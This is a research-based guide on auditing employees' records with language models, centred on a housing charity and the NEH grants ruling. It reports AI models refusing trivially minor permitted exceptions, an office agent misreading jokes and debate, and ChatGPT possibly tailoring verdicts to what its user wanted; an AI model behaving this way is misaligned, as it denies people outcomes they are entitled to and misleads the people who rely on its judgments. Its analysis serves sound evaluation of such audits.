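The best evidence that a text can reveal unstated intentions comes from contracts. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, took real contracts and hid a term that the parties had negotiated, typically one covering what happens if a particular event occurs. Readers had to work out the missing term from the rest of the contract. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing, while practising lawyers were right 59% of the time and language models 88%.

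However, the models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work, and a third from the wording of the particular contract. A model that read staff messages this way would mostly be predicting what a typical employee means. It would do worst on people with unusual reasons, the people an audit is likely to flag. People also write contracts to record what they want, but they rarely write chat messages for that purpose.

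The charity could adapt the method to test its own model. Advisers sometimes explain in a case note why they did something odd. The charity could delete the explanations from 50 such notes, have the model guess them from what remains, and count how often it is right. No published study seems to have tried this with real employees. The test would probably overstate the model's accuracy, because the intentions of advisers who write down their reasons are likely to be easier to infer than those of advisers who don't.

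Feelings seem harder to infer than contract terms. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 people label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, then had strangers and five models label the same posts. Agreement with the writers' own labels ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion, probably because much of what the writers felt was not in the posts. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, did better than the strangers on most emotions, so using human readers instead would not have solved the problem.

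*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found similarly poor agreement in customer-service chats between the emotions participants reported and those outside readers inferred (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement). *PersonaMail* (2026) cites research in which people overestimated how well their tone came across in email, because they "hear" their own meaning as they write. This evidence is indirect because it concerns emotion and tone rather than intention, but an employee's irritation is the sort of clue a model would use to infer disloyalty.

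### When models settle what the text leaves open

A language model may settle on one reading of a message that a careful reader would call ambiguous. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave three models 24 short accounts of unclear behaviour, a quarter of them from workplaces. In one, a supervisor had been unusually cold in two meetings, but nothing explicit had happened. Only 9 of the 72 answers preserved the uncertainty. Many of the others used words such as "maybe" but still steered the user to one conclusion, and all 18 answers about workplaces gave advice that assumed a particular reading. The answers date from March 2025 and one researcher classified them, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

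Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, found models to be more cautious. They gave eight models 604 ambiguous social episodes and asked for a numbered list of plausible explanations. Fewer than 5% of the explanations sounded highly certain. Part of the difference may be because asking for a list invites several possibilities. But 30% of the explanations were negative, and only 18% were positive. When the person telling the story mentioned symptoms of depression, the negative share rose to 39%. A model's view of an employee could therefore depend on the mood of whoever complained.

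The researchers then kept asking about the same event without adding any facts, and the models' answers became more certain. A manager who keeps asking a model what an employee "really meant" may get a firmer answer based on no better evidence. Anyone who does ask about motive should ask once and request several explanations.

Models can also treat harm as a sign of intent. People tend to call a bad side effect intentional more often than a good one, even if the person who caused it had the same attitude in both cases. Psychologists call this the Knobe effect. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) tested for it by having models rate, from 0 to 10, how intentional the side effect was in 80 scenarios. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies but not caring. In others,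 the side effect is good and the person cares just as little.

| Who rated | Harmful side effects | Helpful side effects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

The gap was close to zero in most versions that had not yet gone through fine-tuning, the later training that makes a model's answers fit what people want. These models are small and old, so today's leading models may behave differently, and the human figures come from only 22 people. Managers ask about motive mainly after a flag, when the work seems to have harmed the mission. If today's models share the tendency, that apparent harm would push them toward calling it deliberate.

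Emotional language may add to this. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), emotional framing reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no moral judgements, though more capable models were less susceptible.

The closest evidence from a workplace concerns Team Agent, an AI agent that joined the chats and shared documents of more than 20 teams at a large technology company. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 of its users. The agent handled some etiquette well, for example by persuading two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel to move to a side thread. But it took a sarcastic joke seriously and sent a private message objecting to its language and mood. It also offered to set up a meeting for colleagues who were happily debating in the chat, and it reported differences between versions of a document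 as errors. A mission audit that made the same mistakes could record the joke as hostility and the debate as conflict. The interviews show that the agent misread people in ordinary use, but not how often.

*Sarc7* (2025) notes that sarcasm depends on the speaker's intent and on context shared with listeners. A chat log may contain little of that context. Sometimes a model infers the intent but still responds badly. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) found that the internal activity of six models indicated what the sender of a message was trying to achieve, but three of the six replied to the literal words.

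### The letter and the purpose of a rule

The adviser who paid the arrears without a second signature broke the letter of a procedure. If the payment stopped a wrongful eviction, it also served the mission. How a model treats such a case depends heavily on the question the model is given.

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested language models with rules such as a ban on shoes in a flat, meant to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks only the letter of that rule, while one with filthy bare feet defeats only its purpose. Across 13 models, both letter and purpose affected whether a model said someone had broken the rule, much as they did for people. This held for cases written after the training cutoff of the first models tested. In one group of four models, the letter affected judgments roughly twice as much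 as the purpose.

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, got a less reassuring result when they asked models to decide what to do. In one scenario, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and sets a $10 limit, but the flour costs $10.01. The models almost always refused to buy it, while 92.3% of people bought it. In another, a shop accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer's shirt arrived torn. The models usually refused the return, which 72.7% of people accepted. People also considered the size of the breach. Most approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, but 90.6% refused one 15 miles outside. The models, which date from mid-2025 or earlier, mostly refused both.

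These results are compatible, because someone can agree that the visitor in new shoes broke the rule and still let them in. If an auditor asks whether the adviser broke the procedure, the correct answer is yes, but the auditor learns very little from it about whether the adviser served the mission. The audit should therefore ask separately whether the adviser followed the procedure and whether departing from it helped the tenant.

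Studies of legal judgement suggest how models would handle broader wording. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A driver injures a friend in a car accident outside their home state, and the court has to choose which state's law applies. In some versions, a firm rule requires the court to use the law of the place where the accident happened. In others, a looser standard calls for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the precedents suggest is where both people live. GPT-5 gave the expected answer every time, while the judges gave it 52% of the time.

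Posner and Saran count every departure from the expected answer as an error, as the original experiment did, but they point out that a standard gives judges discretion, so some departures may have been legitimate. A mission statement is much more like a standard than a rule. A model that always applies the most obvious reading of "We keep tenants in their homes" will be consistent, but it will also flag an adviser who helped a tenant escape a violent partner.

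In *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), GPT-4o decided an appeal in a war crimes case. It followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, as law students had done, while the 31 federal judges who decided the same appeal were swayed by sympathy. Sympathy was legally irrelevant, so GPT-4o was right by the formal standard. But at a housing charity, a tenant's circumstances are often a good reason to bend a procedure, so whoever writes the audit criteria has to specify which circumstances count.

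Switching to another model would not remove the difficulty. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), language models acting as judges differed in how broadly they read the same rule, and most read some rules broadly and others narrowly. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that the phrasing of a legal question affects the answers of leading models less than those of smaller ones, but that leading models can still give an implausible answer when they have to choose yes or no.

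Models seem to learn more from the reasons for particular decisions than from general principles. When DiSorbo and colleagues told models to reason from an ethical theory, the models still refused most exceptions. Fine-tuning OpenAI models on just 50 examples of people's explanations brought their decisions closer to people's, including in unrelated scenarios, while examples with yes-or-no answers alone worked less well. This supports writing a reason beside each borderline example in the criteria, although examples in a prompt may have a weaker effect than retraining.

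### Software that claims to read intent

Smarsh and Global Relay already sell employers software that looks for bad conduct in staff messages, according to Human Resources Director's *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?* (2026). The vendors say that keyword filters miss most bullying, while a language model can assess tone, context and recurring patterns across thousands of conversations, and so find an abusive manager before anyone complains.

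Christopher To, who studies human resource management at Rutgers University, accepts that software can follow a manager's messages to several subordinates over years, including exchanges that colleagues never see. But he compares judging from those messages to judging a film from a few scenes, because harsh words may set a legitimate boundary or be a joke between people who trust each other. He would use the output to decide which cases a person examines first, and he urges employers to ask for error rates that somebody outside the company has checked.

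Bullying is also easier to detect in written records than disloyalty, because an abusive message is itself part of the misconduct. A message from someone who secretly opposes the mission may look like anyone else's.

Benjamin Granger, chief workplace psychologist at the software company Qualtrics, says in Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) that language models can now infer how staff feel about an issue, how strongly they feel it and what they intend. Qualtrics sells software for measuring employees' experience, so it benefits if employers believe this. But Granger also says employers should tell staff what they collect, report only combined results and never use them to punish anyone. An audit that flags individuals for their motives would break at least one of these conditions, and there are also legal limits on emotion recognition at work.

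Testing such software requires knowing what the employees really intended. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) solves this by simulating a company whose designers decide which employees are malicious. Models then try to identify those employees from 2,904 records, 96.4% of which are irrelevant. Among models with similar overall scores, the rate of false alarms determined which were usable. A real employer has no list of malicious employees to check the software against, so it can't easily tell whether the model it bought is usable.

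### Scoring acts and asking about motives

The model should score acts and effects, and a person should ask about motives. Every criterion should describe something an observer could see. For example, "The adviser ended the call without discussing any way to stay" is a better criterion than "The adviser undermined the mission," which could lead the model to guess at intent. The model's explanations may still include such guesses, so someone should search them for words such as "deliberately" or "indifferent" and have the model redo any verdict that depends on a guess about intent.

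If the record contains the employee's own explanation, the model should quote it for the human reviewer without judging whether it is sincere. The judge in *VIAS*, by contrast, ignored stated intentions. The charity can also give advisers a box to note why they departed from a procedure. A reason written the same afternoon ("bailiffs due at four, nobody here to sign") is more convincing than one that first appears after the case has been flagged.

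When the record contains no explanation, a human reviewer should show it to the employee and ask an open question, such as "What were you trying to do for this tenant?" People can lie or misremember, but the reviewer can compare the answer with outside facts such as the eviction date. A good answer may also reveal a gap in the criteria.

Whether an act is serious misconduct often depends on intent. If an employee pays the same landlord twice, a charity will respond very differently to a mistake than to a theft. Criminal law draws similar distinctions. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), a study of simulated jurors, separates charges by whether the defendant acted intentionally, recklessly or negligently, because the severity and the sentence vary with the defendant's state of mind.

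This is a good reason to establish intent through an investigation that can examine bank records, question witnesses and hear the employee's side. The audit can start one by reporting that the charity paid the same landlord twice in each of three months. But an open admission or threat may have a very high evidence ratio, so the model should pass the exact words to a person immediately, still without a verdict on motive.

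Leaving motive out of the score means the audit will miss some employees who do harm through many small acts that each look acceptable. An investigator might connect those acts only after suspecting a motive. The model can help by reporting unusual patterns, such as one adviser's tenants leaving their homes twice as often as tenants in similar cases handled by colleagues. That adviser may be pushing tenants out, or colleagues may be referring tenants with violent partners to that adviser.

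## Testing the findings and acting on them

An organization needs to know how often its audit is wrong before it can decide what to do about a flag. To find out, it has to have people check a sample of the model's verdicts on its own staff's work, preferably before any manager sees a flag. Published error rates aren't enough, because a model's errors vary with the criterion, the instructions and the kind of record.

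### Checking the model against people who know the work

Suppose the housing charity's model has flagged 600 of 10,000 calls and passed the rest. The charity should draw calls at random from both groups, say 200 from each. The flagged calls show how many flags are false, and the passed calls show what the audit misses. A plain random sample of 400 would contain only about 24 flags.

Two experienced advisers then rate all 400 calls against the same criteria. They work separately, with names removed from the calls, and don't know which calls the model flagged. If they disagree, a third person decides, or the charity records that the call has no clear answer. If many calls have no clear answer, the charity needs to rewrite the criteria before it attributes errors to the model.

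Say the advisers find that 120 of the 200 flagged calls served the mission, and that 2 of the 200 passed calls did not. Scaled up to all 10,000 calls, that gives:

| | Departs from the mission | Serves the mission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 360 | 600 |
| Passed | 94 | 9,306 | 9,400 |
| Total | 334 | 9,666 | 10,000 |

The audit caught 240 of 334 departures (72%) and wrongly flagged 360 of the 9,666 good calls (3.7%). Two missed calls in a sample of 200 passed calls are enough to imply that the audit misses more than a quarter of all departures. This estimate is very rough. Allowing for chance in those two calls alone, the catch rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 90%, and the charity can narrow that range only by reading more passed calls.

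The charity should work out these rates for each criterion and compare them across groups of staff, for example by job, office and first language, and by sex, age, ethnicity and disability where the law allows. Suppose the audit wrongly flags 10% of one group's good calls and 5% of another's. The charity would need about 435 good calls from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Finding no difference in a smaller sample would not show that the audit is fair.

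Repeat runs are cheaper than human ratings but can't replace them. The model can judge the same 100 calls five times, and a person should review any call whose verdict changes.

The charity should test again whenever the model, prompt, transcription software or case-note template changes. It can keep a fixed set of rated calls for this, but the people who write the prompt shouldn't see those calls, or they may fit the wording to them. The charity should also ask its supplier to announce model updates.

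### Why most flags can be false

Even an audit with low error rates can produce mostly false flags if few people work against the mission. Suppose a hypothetical employer has 2,000 staff, of whom 40 (2%) do so. If the audit catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it will flag 36 people correctly and 98 wrongly.

The audit flags 36 of the 40 staff who act against the mission, but it also wrongly flags 98 of the other 1,960 (5%). Only 27% of its 134 flags are therefore correct. It classifies 95% of all staff correctly, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.40.

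The general formula, where *p* is the share of staff working against the mission, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false-flag rate, is

share of flags that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% increases the share of flagged staff who actually work against the mission only from 27% to 29%. Cutting the false-flag rate from 5% to 1% instead raises it to 65%. Flags are less reliable when the workforce is more loyal. If only 0.5% of staff work against the mission, only about 8% of the people the original audit flags are flagged correctly.

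The example counts people, but a model usually judges individual records, such as calls. If the model wrongly flags just 1% of good calls, an adviser who takes 200 good calls has an 87% chance of at least one false flag. A rule that flags anyone with a single flagged call would soon flag nearly every adviser. The charity should compare each adviser's rate of flagged calls with the normal rate for that job.

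Running the audit every month flags more blameless employees. If each month's errors are independent, a blameless employee has a 54% chance (0.95^12) of going a year without a flag. The audit would flag the other 46% of blameless employees, about 900 people, at least once.

Real errors aren't independent from month to month, because the same model applies the same criteria to the same person's habits. An adviser who helps tenants escape violent partners will arrange moves every month, and one who writes brief notes will keep doing so. The table shows how this affects the 1,960 blameless staff. In every row, the audit wrongly flags an average of 98 of them a month.

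| How the errors fall | Flagged at least once in a year | Flagged three or more times |
|---|---|---|
| Independently each month | 901 (46%) | 38 |
| 4% of blameless staff have an 80% chance each month, and the rest about 2% | 461 (24%) | 81 |
| On the same people every month | 98 (5%) | 98 |

When errors persist, the audit wrongly flags fewer people but flags each of them repeatedly. A manager may decide to act only after three flags, assuming that nobody gets three by accident. This rule works fairly well if errors are independent. It would pick out nearly all of the 40 people working against the mission along with 38 blameless ones, so about half its findings would be right. If errors persist fully, the rule picks out the same people as a single audit, 36 working against the mission and 98 blameless, so the twelve months of data add no information.

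Repeated flags are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. A second check is more useful if it is likely to fail in different ways, such as finding out whether the tenants the adviser worked with still have homes, or having someone who knows the work read the full file. A second model helps less, because models share many of their errors.

### What a finding can support

An audit that is wrong about most of the individuals it flags can still describe a department. If the charity knows its error rates, it can correct for them:

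true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

In the example, the audit flags 6.7% of staff, so the true share is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 2%. This estimate depends heavily on the false-flag rate. If the rate is 4% instead of 5%, the estimate rises to 3.1%, and if it is 6%, the estimate falls to 0.8%. The rate may also differ between departments. A team that handles domestic violence could look disloyal because its good work involves more moves.

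An organization should require more evidence for more serious actions. The levels below are a judgement, since nobody appears to have tested them.

| Use | Evidence needed | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Report on a department | Error rates measured on that department's kind of work, and enough staff that readers can't guess who is who | A bad policy, or an unfair reputation |
| Coaching | A passage in the record that the adviser and manager read together | An awkward half-hour |
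| Pay | Low error rates for each criterion and group, records covering most of the job, and a manager's own rating made before seeing the model's | Lost income, and staff neglecting unrecorded work |
| Dismissal | An investigation whose evidence would justify dismissal if nobody had run the audit | Someone's job |

Coaching is a sensible place to start because the adviser can correct the model on the spot. But the model's mistakes will do little harm only if the charity keeps coaching notes out of later decisions on pay and dismissal. Otherwise, a wrong comment that an adviser let pass may be used as evidence against them months later.

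An audit like the one in the example isn't nearly accurate enough to decide pay. Withholding a bonus from everyone it flags would punish 98 blameless people along with the 36 who are at fault. In dismissal cases, a flag should only start an investigation, and the investigator should be free to conclude that the person did nothing wrong.

### How closely reviewers follow the machine

Most organizations respond to concerns about false flags by promising that a person will check each one. The share of flags that reviewers reject can test that promise. In the base-rate example, about 73% of the flags are false, so careful reviewers should reject about that many. If they reject only 10%, most of the flags they approve are false.

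No published study seems to cover people reviewing a mission audit, but researchers have studied similar reviews in medicine, hiring and government. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 45%. Experience helped, but even these radiologists followed many wrong suggestions about images they could see for themselves.

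A manager deciding whether to act on a model's flag makes a judgement similar to a hiring decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 experiment, Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI. When its recommendations were severely biased by race, people followed them up to about 90% of the time. In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's 2022 study, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters working with a better AI paid less attention and judged applications less accurately than recruiters who knew that theirs was weaker. Improving an audit model could therefore make managers worse at checking its flags.

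Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, and found that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This is only partly reassuring, since people may follow a human expert's wrong advice too. In one of the experiments, participants were also more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype.

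The UK Home Office's asylum tools show how a check can become less thorough even when a person makes every decision. One tool uses a language model to summarize an asylum seeker's interview for the official deciding the claim. In a pilot evaluation published in 2025, the department reported that the tool saved 23 minutes a case and that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. The department removed those summaries from the pilot before officials used them.

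Officials save much of this time by reading less of the transcript, where they would find what the summary left out. If the summary omits a threat that the person described, nothing in it will look wrong. A manager at the charity would have the same problem if they read only the model's explanation of a flag.

Another Home Office tool recommends cases for immigration enforcement. According to documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024, officials had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation but not if they accepted it, which made accepting less work. A mission audit should require reviewers to give a written reason whether they uphold or dismiss a flag, or only when they uphold one.

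To make its reviews more independent, the charity should have each reviewer read the whole record and write down a verdict before seeing the model's. It should also mix in some files that experienced advisers have already cleared, and count how many of the cleared files each reviewer wrongly upholds. Reviewers also need enough time. At two hours each, 134 flags would take 268 hours, or about seven weeks of one person's work. An organization that can't spare that much time every month should run the audit less often or investigate fewer flags rather than rush the reading.

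### The humanities grants ruling

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds historians, writers and museums. Officials had used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to cancel. In May 2026 a federal court in New York declared the cancellations unconstitutional. *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), the judge's opinion, describes the selection in unusual detail.

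President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion, or DEI. NEH staff first rated the grants made under President Biden as low, medium, high or "not applicable" for their connection to DEI and related subjects. Justin Fox, who worked for DOGE, then looked for more grants to cancel among those rated "not applicable". Neither Fox nor a colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, had any experience with grants or government.

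Fox submitted each grant's description to ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters. Fox used this prompt on 1,162 descriptions, according to the American Historical Association, one of the groups that sued. He didn't define DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The descriptions were short entries in a spreadsheet, and neither Fox nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

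The wording "relate at all" was so broad that almost anything could qualify. ChatGPT returned a yes for an edition of ancient Roman laws, for a whaling museum because its planned pavilion was meant to be "inclusive", and for preserving old Boston Pops concert tapes because they were "valuable cultural heritage". One pair of grants comes close to a controlled test. A discussion series about Chinese American veterans got a yes, while one for veterans and the wider community in West Texas got a no because it "focuses on veterans".

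The criterion also conflicted with the agency's own mission. Congress had authorized NEH to support work that reflects the culture of minority and tribal communities, and had told it to give particular regard to underrepresented scholars. A model that applied Fox's question perfectly would still have flagged work that Congress had authorized NEH to support, so no test of the model's accuracy would have revealed the conflict.

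NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, tried to check the results. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had produced the reasons, but could see that some made no sense. McDonald recommended in an email that DOGE spare any grant whose reason showed no DEI component, but conceded in the same email that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation. About 1,477 grants went onto the cancellation lists and about 40 were spared. DOGE sent the notices with McDonald's name on them, though McDonald had not typed it.

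McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds:

- **Free speech.** The government cancelled 1,057 grants because it thought they expressed views it disliked, and others because the previous administration had awarded them. Both violated the First Amendment.
- **Equal protection.** It used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to select grants, which violated the Fifth Amendment. Fox's own keyword list included "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay".
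- **Authority.** Congress had given DOGE no power to choose or cancel NEH grants.

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon answered that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the classifications were the government's own. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not name any grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT's answer. Fox also admitted doing nothing to make sure that ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI didn't discriminate by race.

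McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have tailored its answers and reasons to what Fox seemed to want. That is plausible, but nobody tested it, and ChatGPT did answer no for some grants. An auditor can check for this problem by running the same records through two prompts, "Does this work depart from the mission?" and "Does this work serve the mission?" If the model answers yes to both for many records, the wording of the question is probably affecting its answers more than the contents of the records are.

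The case also shows why an organization should keep its prompts and outputs. An employer that can't show how it produced a flag will struggle to defend that flag, even if it was right. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. After the court ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more.

The court ordered the government to withdraw the cancellations but did not order it to pay the money immediately. The government appealed on July 6, 2026, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

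The ruling concerned grants, not staff, and a higher court may change it. The constitutional limits bind the government but not private charities. The reasoning about responsibility is likely to apply more widely, because discrimination law covers private employers, and an employer that dismissed people based on a model's output would have trouble arguing that the model made the decision.

### What the law requires

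The EU's AI Act treats a mission audit of individuals as "high-risk". Its list of high-risk uses covers promotion, contract termination, task allocation and performance monitoring, as ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* notes. An audit that reports only on whole departments may fall outside the list, as long as it doesn't build profiles of people.

Most of the duties for such systems don't apply yet. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, moved the date for employment to December 2, 2027. The change took effect on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The delay was meant to allow time to prepare the necessary standards and support, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).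 The postponed duties include risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and telling workers before using the system on them.

Employers already have to support AI literacy among the staff who operate these systems, though Lewis Silkin explains that the Omnibus no longer requires a specific level.

The Act's ban on emotion recognition at work has applied since February 2, 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Omnibus rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the Act. The ban covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it forbids software that tracks call-centre workers' anger through their voices, but not software that infers feelings from written text alone. The charity could therefore use its model to check a transcript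 for signs of irritation without breaching this ban, but could not use a tool that detects irritation from the voice in a recording. Because outside readers judge writers' feelings poorly, the charity would be wise not to assess emotion in transcripts either.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Dismissal clearly has such effects, and a pay cut very probably does. The exceptions include explicit consent, but employers will find it hard to rely on consent because employees can't easily refuse. Where an exception based on consent or a contract applies, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

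An employer can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a person who merely approves the result. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber dismissed drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a mission score that managers nearly always follow, though no court appears to have ruled on one.

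Britain has since relaxed its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows fully automated decisions in more cases, but restricts them more tightly when they involve sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. People keep the right to learn about a significant decision, contest it and have a human intervene.

The United States has no general equivalent, so the rules depend on where people work:

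| Place | In force | Main effect on an audit of staff |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Enforced since July 2023 | Requires a yearly bias audit and notice for tools that substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions |
| California, civil-rights rules | October 2025 | Apply discrimination law to automated employment decisions, and require employers to keep the records for four years |
| Illinois | January 2026 | Bans AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as promotion, discipline and discharge, and requires notice to employees |
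| California, privacy rules | January 2027 for automated decisions | Require notice, access and an opt-out or human appeal when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decisions on matters such as pay and dismissal |

The California privacy rules apply to larger businesses and generally not to charities. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed it, so an employer there should check the current text. Federal discrimination law applies in every state, which is another reason to measure false flags for each group of staff.

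### An appeal that can change the result

An employee can contest a flag only if they know the reason for it. The NEH notices are a good example of what to avoid, because they described grants as no longer serving the agency's needs and subject to termination for "several reasonable causes", but didn't mention that a model had linked the projects to DEI. A whaling museum could have answered that claim in a sentence if it had been told about it.

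The charity should give a flagged adviser the criterion, the verdict, the words the model quoted and the whole record it read. The adviser should have perhaps ten working days to respond, with help from a colleague or union representative if they want it, and should be able to add facts missing from the record. A short explanation may be enough, such as "She was leaving a violent partner, and I didn't write that down." The charity should suspend any consequences in the meantime, unless someone is in danger.

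The person who hears the appeal needs the authority to overturn the flag and should not be the manager who upheld it. They should read the record and the adviser's response before the model's explanation, and give written reasons for their decision. The EU's directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026, requires platforms to answer a worker's request for review within two weeks. The directive covers only people who work through digital platforms, but two weeks is a reasonable deadline for a charity too.

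A successful appeal should also help people who didn't appeal. If the model flagged one adviser for helping a tenant escape violence, it has probably flagged others for the same thing. The charity should find every flag based on the same criterion, correct those that share the mistake, and add the case to its borderline examples. It then has to test the new wording, since fixing one error can easily cause another.

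The number of appeals is a poor measure of how well the audit works. New staff, people on temporary contracts and people who fear their manager may not contest a false flag. The charity should have someone review a random sample of the flags that nobody contested. If 30 of 50 turn out to be false, people stayed quiet because they didn't feel able to complain.

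## How staff respond to being audited

Staff who know that a model will read their records can get a better result by doing the work better or by describing it better. Documentation gaming means changing the description to improve the score without improving the work. The motive need not be cynical, since an adviser at the housing charity who was once wrongly flagged for brief notes has a good reason to write longer ones.

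### Ways of gaming the record

The simplest way for staff to look better in an audit without changing their work is to repeat the mission's vocabulary in their notes. For the same five-minute call, an adviser can write "explored every way to keep the tenant in their home" instead of "discussed rent arrears". Criteria that require particular acts, such as ringing the landlord, make this harder, because an adviser who didn't ring would have to invent the call.

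Selective reporting is harder to spot because every sentence can be true. An adviser might write a full page about each of the six tenancies they saved this month and one line about each of the four they lost. The five-bullet email to US federal workers made this easy because workers chose which five things to mention.

Relabelling means describing ordinary work in terms of the mission, such as calling the Monday staff meeting a "homelessness prevention review". Some relabelling is honest, though. A hospital network engineer who explains that the clinics depend on the network is telling the auditor something that isn't clear from the job title.

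Staff who have a model write their reports can use the other three methods with almost no effort. An adviser pastes in rough notes and the charity's criteria, and gets back a fluent case note that addresses each criterion. The same tool helps advisers who write slowly or in a second language to record good work properly, so banning it would hurt some of the people an audit already treats worst.

Staff could also add text to a record just to sway the model, which is another reason for people to read some of the records themselves.

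### Gaming in public services

Nobody seems to have measured how often staff game a mission audit. Public services with numerical targets provide the closest long-term evidence of how people behave when a score has consequences.

In the early 2000s, England's ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood report in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) that about a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under eight minutes. The services also differed widely in the share of calls they classed as life-threatening, which could reflect relabelling or a vague definition.

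In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimate that teachers or administrators cheated seriously on tests in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago elementary classrooms each year. They looked for suspicious patterns of answers, such as a whole class giving the same correct answers to a run of hard questions. They also found that cheating rose when the incentives to cheat grew stronger.

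In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009), Steven Kelman and John Friedman examined whether English emergency departments gamed a rule that they should deal with patients within four hours. Waits fell dramatically, and the researchers found no sign that hospitals had neglected other work or manipulated the figures. Other researchers did notice a rush of patients leaving just before the four-hour limit, which might mean that staff hurried at the end or adjusted the times.

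An organization should therefore check for gaming without assuming that it always happens. The emergency target may have worked because patients want shorter waits for their own sake. A mission score is much further from the result that matters, since a better case note does not in itself help a tenant.

### When a good report costs nothing

A report is useful as evidence only if people who do good work are more likely to write a good one. Suppose that half of the charity's staff serve the mission. Working unaided, 80% of them write a convincing report, and so do 30% of the others. The probability that the writer of a convincing report serves the mission is

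(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.73

The report has raised the probability from 50% to 73%. Then everyone starts using a language model, and the shares who write a convincing report rise to 95% and 90%:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.51

The reports are better written than before, though nobody's work has changed, and a convincing report now raises the probability that a staff member is acting in line with the mission by only about one percentage point. An auditor who sorted staff by whether their reports were convincing would have classified 75% of them correctly before the reports improved and 52.5% afterward, hardly better than a coin toss.

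Poor reports are somewhat informative in this example, because only a third of the people who still write them serve the mission. But these people make up 7.5% of staff, and in a real office they may be the ones who don't use a language model.

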